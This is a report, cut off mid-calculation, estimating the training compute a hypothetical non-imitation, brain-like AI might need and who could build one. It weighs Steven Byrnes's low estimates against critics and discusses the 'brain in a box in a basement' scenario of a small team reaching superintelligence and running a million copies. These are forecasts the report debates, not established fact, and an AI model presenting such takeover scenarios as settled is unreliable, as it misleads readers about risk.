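# How much training compute a next-paradigm AI might need, and who could then build it

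## Training compute and learning without imitation

Researchers disagree about how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI by a method other than imitating human text. Human-level here means able to learn and do the full range of human intellectual work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a single gaming graphics card could be enough, while others expect the first such system to need a data centre.

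A current AI system is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the system does its task well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which requires chips that cost money. Millions of people own a gaming graphics card, but very few organisations own a data centre full of AI chips, so the disagreement about training compute is also about who could build next-paradigm AI. In this report, that term usually means a hypothetical AI whose main learning method differs from that of today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and does not rest on imitation.

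### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as adding 2.5 to 3.1. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. Because the totals have more than twenty zeros, people in the field usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10²⁴.

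Training compute means all the operations used to produce one trained system. It excludes the experiments developers run beforehand to find a recipe that works, and it excludes inference, which is running the finished system for users. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than its predecessor's, but that GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably took more compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute had grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference takes up 44% of OpenAI's compute. Training, experiments and inference compete for the same chips. In December 2026 Elon Musk publicly asked to rent other people's hardware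 to run his company's chatbot Grok, so that he could keep the unrented part of his own Colossus 2 supercomputer for training, IBTimes UK reported in *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

Nobody has invented such a system yet, and whoever discovers a new learning method needs compute for the failed attempts as well as the successful one, while someone who copies a published method needs it only for the final training run. An estimate of training compute, however low, does not include the compute needed to find the method.

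To work out the training compute of a given run, one multiplies four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Take GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. Leaked data that the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis studied, and that Transformer reports, suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia's specification gives the A100 a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ninety-five days is 8.2 million seconds. Assume a utilisation of one third, which is ordinary for a large run of that period, and the sum is:

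25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × ⅓ × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure in its database of large models. It also started from the hardware and the length of the run, so the agreement checks the arithmetic but is not independent evidence. Utilisation is the least certain input. The total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ at 25% utilisation and 2.6 × 10²⁵ at 40%, a small difference when the dispute is over several orders of magnitude.

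The same rule, applied to a single gaming card, illustrates the other end of the disagreement. A high-end card has a peak speed on the order of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so in a year at one-third utilisation it performs about 10²¹ FLOP. Training GPT-4 on it would have taken about 20,000 years.

### A reference price

Chip rental prices let us convert operations into dollars. The standard unit is an hour on an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that followed the A100 and is about three times as fast. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals put the price at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price, across 36 listings from 34 providers, was $3.53. The two series cover different providers and different days, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure the discount that buyers get. What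 people paid is the better guide to cost, so every dollar figure from here on uses $2.74 unless a source gives its own price.

The price changes more than a single figure suggests. A composite index that SemiAnalysis describes in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in early 2026. But the price of longer contracts rose from roughly $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10 to $2.70 the following April, when the chip was three years old.

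An H100 with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the same one-third utilisation performs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A dollar therefore buys a little over 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run the size of GPT-4's would take some 18 million H100-hours and cost about $48 million. That estimate is probably too low. Musk told providers that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, where network speed matters little, and rising significantly for large blocks with high-quality networking. He was talking about newer chips, but if the pattern holds generally, the reference price fits a small run better than a large one.

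### How large frontier runs are

A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was the run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24 times the training compute of GPT-4 and would cost about $1.2 billion at the reference price. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

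The figures rest on evidence of very uneven quality. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP. For one of them, Inflection-2, the developer had simply announced the number. For most of the others Epoch AI had to reconstruct it, and five of the better-known entries show how:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Cost at $2.74 per H100-hour |
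|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and length of the run | $48 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Size of the model and amount of text | $87 million |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Scores on benchmark tests | $150 million |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with Anthropic's smaller models | $350 million |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, training time, and statements by xAI and Musk | $1.1 billion |

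Epoch AI infers a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. Its estimate is the median over all the benchmarks available. To test the method, the researchers hid the known values one at a time and tried to recover them. They were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the worst misses was for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, where they got 4.6 × 10²⁴ and the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

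Benchmark scores cannot be used to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of their score comes from computation they do while answering, so the score is a poor guide to their training compute. The list therefore gives no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also gives none for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, for other reasons. OpenAI and Google do not disclose enough for a direct calculation, and the estimates for Anthropic's models rely on benchmark scores and the company's remarks about what a training run cost. Meta and several Chinese developers had published the size of their models and training data, which is enough to calculate training compute directly.

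The largest run at the end of 2026 is therefore probably bigger than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4, released in July 2025, still led the list a year later in a field that had been growing fivefold annually, the companies with bigger runs were most likely not publishing the details. Continuing the trend from Grok 4 to December 2026 gives about 5 × 10²⁷. The true figure may be lower. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in autumn 2025 that he did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, until 2027, mainly because of a shortage of chips. Such a run would occupy at least 200,000 of them, and at the start of 2025 OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work.

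The hardware has since caught up. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. Forty such runs take 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a site that could do forty a month could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five weeks. Money isn't an obstacle either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the reference price, that would buy about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though it also has to cover experiments and inference. A fair guess for the largest run of late 2026 is between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and nobody outside the companies can narrow that range much.

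Runs of Grok's size are no longer rare. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

### Imitation and learning from results

All of those models began with imitation learning, which means learning to produce what humans produced in the same situation. For example, a chess program can learn from the records of a million games between masters. For each position, it predicts the next move, then adjusts its parameters to make the move the master played more likely. This training doesn't use the result of the game. A language model learns the same way from text, by predicting the next word of a sentence that a person wrote.

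In reinforcement learning, the program learns from rewards for the results of its own actions. The chess program now plays whole games against a fixed opponent, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts itself to make the moves from the games it won more likely. It can discover moves that no master ever played, but it can also waste many games, because at first it moves at random and loses nearly every time.

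Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the learner. The copy improves whenever the learner does, so the games stay evenly matched and the learner keeps getting informative results from its first random moves onward. A system can learn chess this way from the rules, without any human games.

An imitator learns from the moves of a master who spent years learning to choose well, so it benefits from that experience at every move. A reinforcement learner gets one number at the end of the game and must work out which of forty moves led to that result. It must also generate the games, and the operations this takes count as training compute because they go into producing the trained system.

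Today's language models learn partly by imitation and partly from the results of their own attempts. After pretraining, which is the imitation stage, developers put them through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training makes the successful kind more likely. Transformer describes how in 2025 this stage at first offered gains comparable to those of a larger pretraining run for a tiny fraction of the cost, and how by that autumn the costs of the two were drawing level. A next-paradigm AI would therefore differ from a language model in degree, since both would learn from their own results but the next-paradigm AI would do so without first learning by imitation.

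Researchers disagree about how much each training stage contributes to the ability of current models. Those who credit reinforcement learning with much of it point to timing. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 also fits this view, since it disappointed even though OpenAI gave it more pretraining than its successor. But Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and a trend in a single index can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from everything else that changed in those years.

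The other side holds that larger pretraining runs still drive the big jumps. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, insisted in 2025 that pretraining was not dead and that developers were only putting it off while they used up the easier gains from reasoning. In 2026, some online commenters argued that Anthropic had built its previous Claude models by applying reinforcement learning to a single pretrained base, and that Claude Mythos was more advanced because it had a new and far more expensive base. Their argument relies on guesses about training budgets.

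Better disclosure would help, but it might not settle the matter, because the stages depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds. A model pretrained on most of the mathematics on the internet will occasionally produce a correct solution to a hard problem, which can then be rewarded, while a model that starts from random weights will produce gibberish every time. The gains that companies have made by adding reinforcement learning to pretraining are therefore weak evidence about how much compute training would need without pretraining.

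### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

People who expect next-paradigm AI to need little training compute often start from how little experience humans need to learn, which makes it easy to confuse sample efficiency with compute efficiency. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and compute efficiency is how few operations it needs to get there. A learner can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

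An example with invented numbers shows how a chess program can have better sample efficiency but worse compute efficiency than another. The first program learns in the plain way described above and reaches a certain strength after 10,000 games. If each game takes one unit of computation, its training takes 10,000 units. The second program also learns to predict its opponent's replies. After each real game, it plays 50 imagined games against that prediction and learns from those too. (This is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to plan or practise.) It reaches the same strength after only 1,000 real games, but it has also played 50,000 imagined ones. If each imagined game takes as much computation as a real one, its training takes 51,000 units. The second program therefore needs a tenth as many real games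 as the first but about five times as much computation.

Which program is better depends on whether real experience or computation is scarcer. For a robot that breaks things when it fails, reducing the number of real attempts is well worth the extra computation. For a game that runs inside a computer, a real game takes no more computation than an imagined one, so the first program is better. But a program that learns from imagined games doesn't always need more computation. If the second program needed only five imagined games for each real one, it would use 6,000 units of computation, and it would need both less computation and fewer real games than the first.

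A child learns to speak after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a language model. The child is therefore far more sample-efficient, but we can't infer from this alone how many operations the child's brain performed while learning.

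## The case that very little compute would be enough

Byrnes bases his low estimate on how much computation a human brain does while growing up. If we knew the brain's speed, we could multiply it by the twenty years a twenty-year-old engineer's brain has been running. That many operations must be enough to produce a human-level mind, because the engineer's brain has already produced one. Byrnes thinks this number is small by the standards of modern chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming card would be enough both to train a system with human abilities from scratch and to run it at human speed. He also estimates that training would take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022, by which he means GPT-4.

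Byrnes wrote in a June 2026 comment that his argument isn't based on sample efficiency, although some readers have taken it that way. He called it unfair to compare a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours with self-driving systems that train for years, because the teenager also brings years of life experience to the lessons.

### An older idea

"Brain in a box in a basement" is a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, defended a decade or two ago. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (far better than people at essentially all intellectual work) within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs very little hardware and becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving its own design. Byrnes accepts most of this, but he thinks the self-improvement is unnecessary, since anyone with a human-level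 design could speed it up and run a million copies. He says most AI safety researchers consider the scenario either extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted.

Yudkowsky has made claims about much weaker hardware than a gaming card. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Yudkowsky said that a superintelligent designer could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers eventually got it onto a home computer from 1995, though that might take them a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He doubts the one about the 286 because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems to him too little for knowledge of a complicated world. Byrnes's own claim could be true even if Yudkowsky was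 wrong about both machines, because it is about what ordinary researchers could manage a few years after learning how to build such a system, while Yudkowsky was talking about the ultimate limits of efficiency.

### An algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes starts from the claim that there is a general learning algorithm nobody has discovered. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units that all follow more or less the same learning algorithm and start out random, as an untrained neural network does. The same algorithm learns to see, speak, move and do science. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, but only toy simulations based on them. If one of those theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does.

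He also thinks this algorithm doesn't get its power from imitation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained without any grammatical text would never do that.

Something in the human head almost certainly learns to do human intellectual work. It is less certain that the cortex is mainly responsible, since older structures beneath it also take part in learning, but Byrnes says the argument works just as well for the whole brain.

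Byrnes then argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple. The genome has to specify the design of the brain, and the whole human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information (three billion letters at two bits each). Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that had served their ancestors on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

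Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered in the comments that a simple algorithm can still take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but developing these models took many years of research, and the brain looks more complicated to him. A simple algorithm can also need a lot of compute to run. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation would fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it. So if Byrnes is right about the simple core, a small group has a better chance of finding it, but we don't know how much compute it would use.

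His next premise is that the record of language models can't settle that question. Forecasters often extend the curve of these models' performance against training compute, but Byrnes argues that each kind of algorithm has its own curve. He cites a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, which found different curves for transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he adds that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together reduced training compute by less than a factor of ten. In the earlier *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he saw no reason to expect a brain-like algorithm to follow the scaling laws of deep neural networks.

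This premise removes an objection to a low estimate but doesn't support the estimate itself, because an unknown algorithm could as easily need more compute than a transformer as less. The low figure therefore depends on Byrnes's opinions about what computations the brain performs and how. He calls it a guess based largely on those opinions.

Byrnes's view of reinforcement learning seems at first to weaken his case, because it suggests that a system that learns from rewards and planning, without imitation, might need far more compute than a language model. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), he argues that a language model gets orders of magnitude less information from an hour of reinforcement learning on a chip than from an hour of imitation. He suggests that if reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of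 the information.

He gave a partial answer in February 2026, when Liron Shapira interviewed him for the podcast *Doom Debates*. He said the reinforcement learning in a brain-like system could be quite ordinary, because the advantage would come from a better learning algorithm and world model underneath it. Such a model can learn from everything the system observes, whereas rewards arrive only occasionally. This makes his position coherent, but nobody else can check how much compute the better algorithm would take, because he thinks the world isn't ready for it and won't describe it.

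### From running to training

Byrnes's 2023 essay is mostly about running a human-level system, and the two probabilities given here are for running one rather than training it. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, would be enough to run the system at human speed. He gave 85% that a single gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or better. To count as human-level, the system had to match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology. Byrnes also assumed about three years of improvement after the method became widely known.

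Both depend on his estimate that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough to match a brain. He derives this from the rate at which signals cross the brain's synapses. A 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by his figure. At the time, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times higher than his estimate, even though they were forecasting a system that had to pass an easier test.

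Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in a 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes did not change his probabilities, and he argues that most of what a brain stores lies dormant at any moment, so a PC might be able to keep much of it in slower memory. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, thinks that training would take roughly 1,000 cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic. If Cannell is right, the hardware would cost about $1.6 million at the card's launch price, even if training needs as few operations as Byrnes thinks.

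Byrnes estimates training compute from running compute by analogy with people. Turning a newborn into a competent engineer takes about twenty years of brain computation, and a year of the engineer's work takes one, so the ratio of training to running is about 20. For AI, he cites a ratio of "several hundred million" from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who apparently extrapolated it from large language models. At that ratio, the compute used to train one system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

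The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of training compute to the compute used in a year of work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a year of work takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Multiplying by 20 gives a training compute of 6 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying by 300 million gives about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is at least 200 times more than the largest run of late 2026 probably used. People who agree about the speed of the brain could therefore still disagree about whether a small office could do the training or whether it would take more chips than any company owns.

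Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap, but mostly attributes it to the algorithms being different. Carl Shulman, among other researchers, has proposed that a learner with the brain's capacity would ideally train for millions of years, but early humans died long before that for unrelated reasons. Byrnes suspects there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap, partly because he thinks the brain's memory is too small for the proposal to work. Even if Shulman is right, this wouldn't weaken the low estimate much, because a brain-like system could keep improving with more training but would still need only twenty years to reach human level.

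### Whether the figures agree

Byrnes has given several figures for training, for different purposes. The table converts them to operations and to time on one RTX 4090 (8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) or ten H100s (10¹⁶ FLOP/s in total), assuming 100% utilisation.

| Byrnes's figure | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 7.6 years | 23 days |
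| Twenty years of a brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²² | 24 years | 10 weeks |
| "Many months" on one card, taken as a year | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1 year | 3 days |
| "A couple weeks" on ten H100s | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.6 years | 2 weeks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a fairly narrow range for guesses of this kind, and all of them are at least 300 times lower than GPT-4's training compute. But the single gaming card fits poorly with the other figures. Byrnes says that training on one card might take many months, while his comparison with GPT-4 implies about 7.6 years. Part of the gap arises because 8.3 × 10¹³ is the card's speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the card at about twice that speed for 16-bit operations, which the H100 figure also uses, and at that speed training would take a little under four years. At a realistic utilisation of one third, it would take more than eleven.

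Byrnes expects researchers to train on "ten H100s or whatever" rather than one, and expects training to take a couple of weeks. At one-third utilisation, ten H100s would need about ten weeks to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP. Renting them for that long would cost about $46,000 at the reference price of $2.74 per GPU-hour.

Training in two weeks is harder if the system needs as much experience as a person does. Fitting twenty years into two weeks takes a speed-up of about 520. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten H100s at full speed provide a speed-up of only 100. Running copies in parallel doesn't close the gap, because it spreads the same operations over more chips. The system would have to use about a fifth of the operations a brain performs in twenty years, or a fifteenth at realistic utilisation. Byrnes thinks this is likely, because he regards 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound and believes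 that human upbringing is inefficient for a developer's purposes. Both claims are plausible, but neither has been measured.

Ten H100s for a few months is therefore a fairer summary of Byrnes's position than one gaming card. Even that run, at 2 × 10²² FLOP, would be at least 50,000 times smaller than the probable largest run of late 2026. When Byrnes repeated the claim in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he added the condition "if efficiently implemented". In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he says the most likely way he could be wrong is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, make up for it with more chips, and still not find it years later.

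### The example of the Riemann hypothesis

If 2 × 10²² FLOP is enough to train transformative AI, the hardware has been good enough for years, yet nobody has done it. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential report on the compute needed for transformative AI, counted this against low estimates. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she points out that such estimates imply a substantial chance that someone could have trained such a system with less compute than the largest run of 2019, which used about 10²³ FLOP.

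Byrnes answers that the algorithm was missing, and that valuable ideas sometimes go unfound for a long time. He concedes that this is rare for technologies with extreme profit potential, but offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as things that someone could have invented earlier. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had proved it despite a $1 million prize, and that companies wouldn't necessarily have succeeded even by spending billions of dollars on it for a decade. He added that a proof that is hard to find need not be intricate, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

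On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Three months earlier, in August, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude could not resolve the problem.

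The proof supports Byrnes's point that the absence of a brain-like algorithm today is weak evidence that none exists. A problem can go unsolved for 167 years, even with fame and money on offer, and then be solved within weeks. But the proof seems to weaken his doubt about spending. AI companies did put billions of dollars into systems that can do mathematics, and the problem was solved. The money went into general systems rather than this one conjecture, but those systems can also work on learning algorithms.

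The Riemann hypothesis also no longer illustrates how a simple answer could stay hidden. The proof fills 175,187 files. Lean spells out steps that a mathematician would skip, so the length exaggerates the difficulty, and somebody may yet find a much shorter argument. But the rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI is also long. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his draft runs to 900 pages and is still incomplete after nearly 12 years of work. So far the problem's history fits a pattern in which the first solution is enormous and any compact one comes later. The length of a proof is not evidence of how much compute a learning algorithm needs.

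### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He states this in *Foom & Doom 1* without arguing for it, but his compute estimate doesn't depend on it. Even if a method that needs a lot of compute reached superintelligence first, one that needs very little could still exist. The belief does affect his forecast, because he imagines the low-compute method arriving in a world that has nothing comparable and is unprepared for it.

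In the February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he withdrew his earlier word "plateau" and said that the abilities of language models would probably have surprised him if he'd had to predict them. He still denies that they can invent new knowledge and keep building on it. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in that position invented language, science and a global economy. He thinks language models couldn't do the same, because they can hold a new idea only in their context window, the limited text they are working with at the time. He allowed that a model might come up with an important mathematical concept, but said it couldn't absorb the concept, play with it for months and then build the next one on top.

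Mathematics has since become the best available test of this. *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that AI systems had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. Before most of those results, Byrnes wrote in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that mathematicians who study such proofs learn something new only in the way that we learn a stranger's name. They already have the background knowledge, or can get it from human-written textbooks, and the new result fits into it quickly.

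That description doesn't fit the Riemann proof so well. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were pretty sure that a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians haven't yet worked through enough of the proof to tell whether its 17 million lines contain many new concepts, each building on the last, or mostly apply known techniques at inhuman length. The first would mean that a language model has done something very close to what Byrnes said it couldn't do, while the second would be consistent with his claim.

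The proof also falls short of what Byrnes means by human-level AI. His example is a system that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whereas Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach. As Understanding AI points out, the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Byrnes admits he finds it hard to turn the limits he has in mind into predictions about what future language models will fail to do. This makes his claim difficult to refute, so the lack of a refutation is little evidence that it is true.

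The same proof weakens Byrnes's prediction about who will find the new algorithm. He expects language models to help only as other research tools do, such as Google or the programming library PyTorch. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of the work, which suggests that it contributed more than tools like these do. If a learning algorithm that needs little compute exists, systems like Claude should speed up its discovery. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that the public didn't have, so a company with enormous data centres may well find the algorithm before the researchers with toy models whom Byrnes has in mind.

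## The case that learning from little data costs more computation

A machine could learn from less data, but most of the known ways to get more out of each example use more computation on it. A child learns from far less data than a language model does, but an essay of June 2026 rejects the conclusion that a machine with the brain's learning algorithm would therefore also need much less computation. The essayist argues that people learn quickly because they come to a new task with strong expectations about the world, their senses have already supplied years of rich data, and their brains are very large.

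The essayist concludes that training a human-level AI would probably take at least a thousand of the best consumer graphics cards running for a year. Each card performs about 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the minimum is about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 50 times Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²², but only a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. The essayist seems to expect the requirement to be well above this minimum, since most of the methods that might close the gap with humans seem to need more compute than frontier systems use now.

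Byrnes's estimate rests mainly on the brain's computation rather than on sample efficiency, which limits what the essay can prove against it. If the brain learns from less data by doing more computation, for example by going over old memories, a count of everything it does in twenty years already includes those operations. An argument about sample efficiency can therefore show that engineers with today's methods would need more computation than a brain does, but not that a brain needs more operations than it performs.

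### What people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's expectations help them play a new game. They built a small browser game where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, and carries a key to a door. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't explain the goal or what earned the reward. They then redrew the game to hide its familiar cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

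| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks among coloured decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform a different colour | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All object cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

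In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

This game was too large for the reinforcement-learning agents of the time, so the comparison between people and machine used a smaller one. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty, who played the same game with uninformative textures, took two minutes and 6,500 actions. An agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions for either version.

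Hiding the cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If the elevenfold slowdown from the larger game carried over to the small one, people would still need about 120 times fewer actions than the agent. By that estimate, knowing what things look like explains roughly one of the gap's three orders of magnitude. Players' knowledge as a whole must explain more, because even in the hardest version they still understood gravity and the arrow keys. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. The agent is also old, and newer ones such as EfficientZero V2 learn from far fewer actions.

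A fairer comparison would use a machine that has already been trained. The essayist points out that a frontier language model often picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or uses a new programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from trained models. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking schemes for each new skill. That spending shows what it takes to make a product reliable, but not the least data a model would need to learn the skill. Patel cites no experiment that measures this minimum.

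Patel has a better answer to the claim that evolution did the brain's pretraining. The genome is far too small to store the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model, so evolution can't have passed on a trained network. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning. The essayist largely agrees, but adds that developers would have to find substitutes for whatever evolution found, and that this search would take compute too.

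To account for what people learn before they ever drive, Byrnes imagines giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by thirty hours of driving lessons. He says no algorithm known today could then drive, and that self-driving companies would have taken this much easier route if one could. The essayist gives a 60% chance that a vastly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The essayist also thinks a few ideas are still missing for learning the way people do, and expects them to need more compute of some form, but admits that this may be a failure of imagination. These are all predictions about systems that nobody has built.

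### Words and sensory data

By age 12, a child has encountered about 100 million words. The largest training sets that developers of open models have disclosed contain up to 40 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), which is 400,000 times as much. Patel compares the 200 million tokens a person encounters by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions used to train a frontier model, and puts the gap at close to a millionfold.

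The comparison changes completely if we count what the child sees. The essayist starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres per eye. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The second eye sees nearly the same scene as the first, so it adds only 20%. A child is awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds in twelve years, which gives:

10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸ seconds) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

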